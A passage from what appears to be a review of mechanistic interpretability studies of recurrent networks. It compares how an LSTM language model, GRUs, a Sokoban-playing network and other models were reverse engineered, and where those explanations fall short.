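| Network | Size of the hidden state | What the explanation uses | Weights explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM language model | 1,300 units | Three specialized units, found by ablation and decoding | Connections among the three |
| GRUs that repeat sequences | 48 to 1,024 units | A fitted description of the state, tested by editing it | None directly |
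| Sokoban player | 96 channels on a 10 by 10 board | Channels that can be read as maps | Kernels that start, extend, stop and choose plans |
| Networks driven by noise | 150 units | Motion around a loop and a small group of switching units | Connections among the switching units and two larger groups |
| Extracted automata | Varies | A table of states and transitions | None |

The nonlinear functions may even have helped in the cases where single units or channels had a clear role. The input-switched networks of Foerster and colleagues work equally well in any basis, whereas functions that act on each coordinate separately favor aligning what a network stores with its units. The 1,024-unit GRU showed this alignment, using different groups of units for different positions.

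Of these networks, only the LSTM language model learned from ordinary text, so reverse engineering isn't limited to networks trained on artificial tasks. But it may require artificial test sentences. On a set of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing unit 988 lowered it by less than 10 points. The role of unit 988 became clear only in sentences built to isolate it. Lakretz and colleagues also explained only one grammatical feature, carried mainly by 13 of the model's 1,300 units.

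Smaller networks aren't necessarily easier to reverse engineer. Explaining the smallest GRUs required a new kind of hypothesis, while the larger ones had enough room to give each position its own subspace, which standard tools can find. Csordás and colleagues doubt that size rules out onion representations in large language models, because these models have to fit an enormous number of features into a comparatively small state, but they did not test this.

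The Sokoban network is readable largely because of its design. Every channel is a map of the board, so researchers could view it beside the game, and the same small kernel applies at every square. They could also compare each plan with the moves that followed. An LSTM that reads text has no such spatial layout, and nobody knows in advance what a correct plan for the rest of a sentence would be.

Even the Sokoban study leaves some of its network's behaviour unexplained, and all of these explanations depend on running the networks, so none would meet the standard that ARC applied in AlgZoo.
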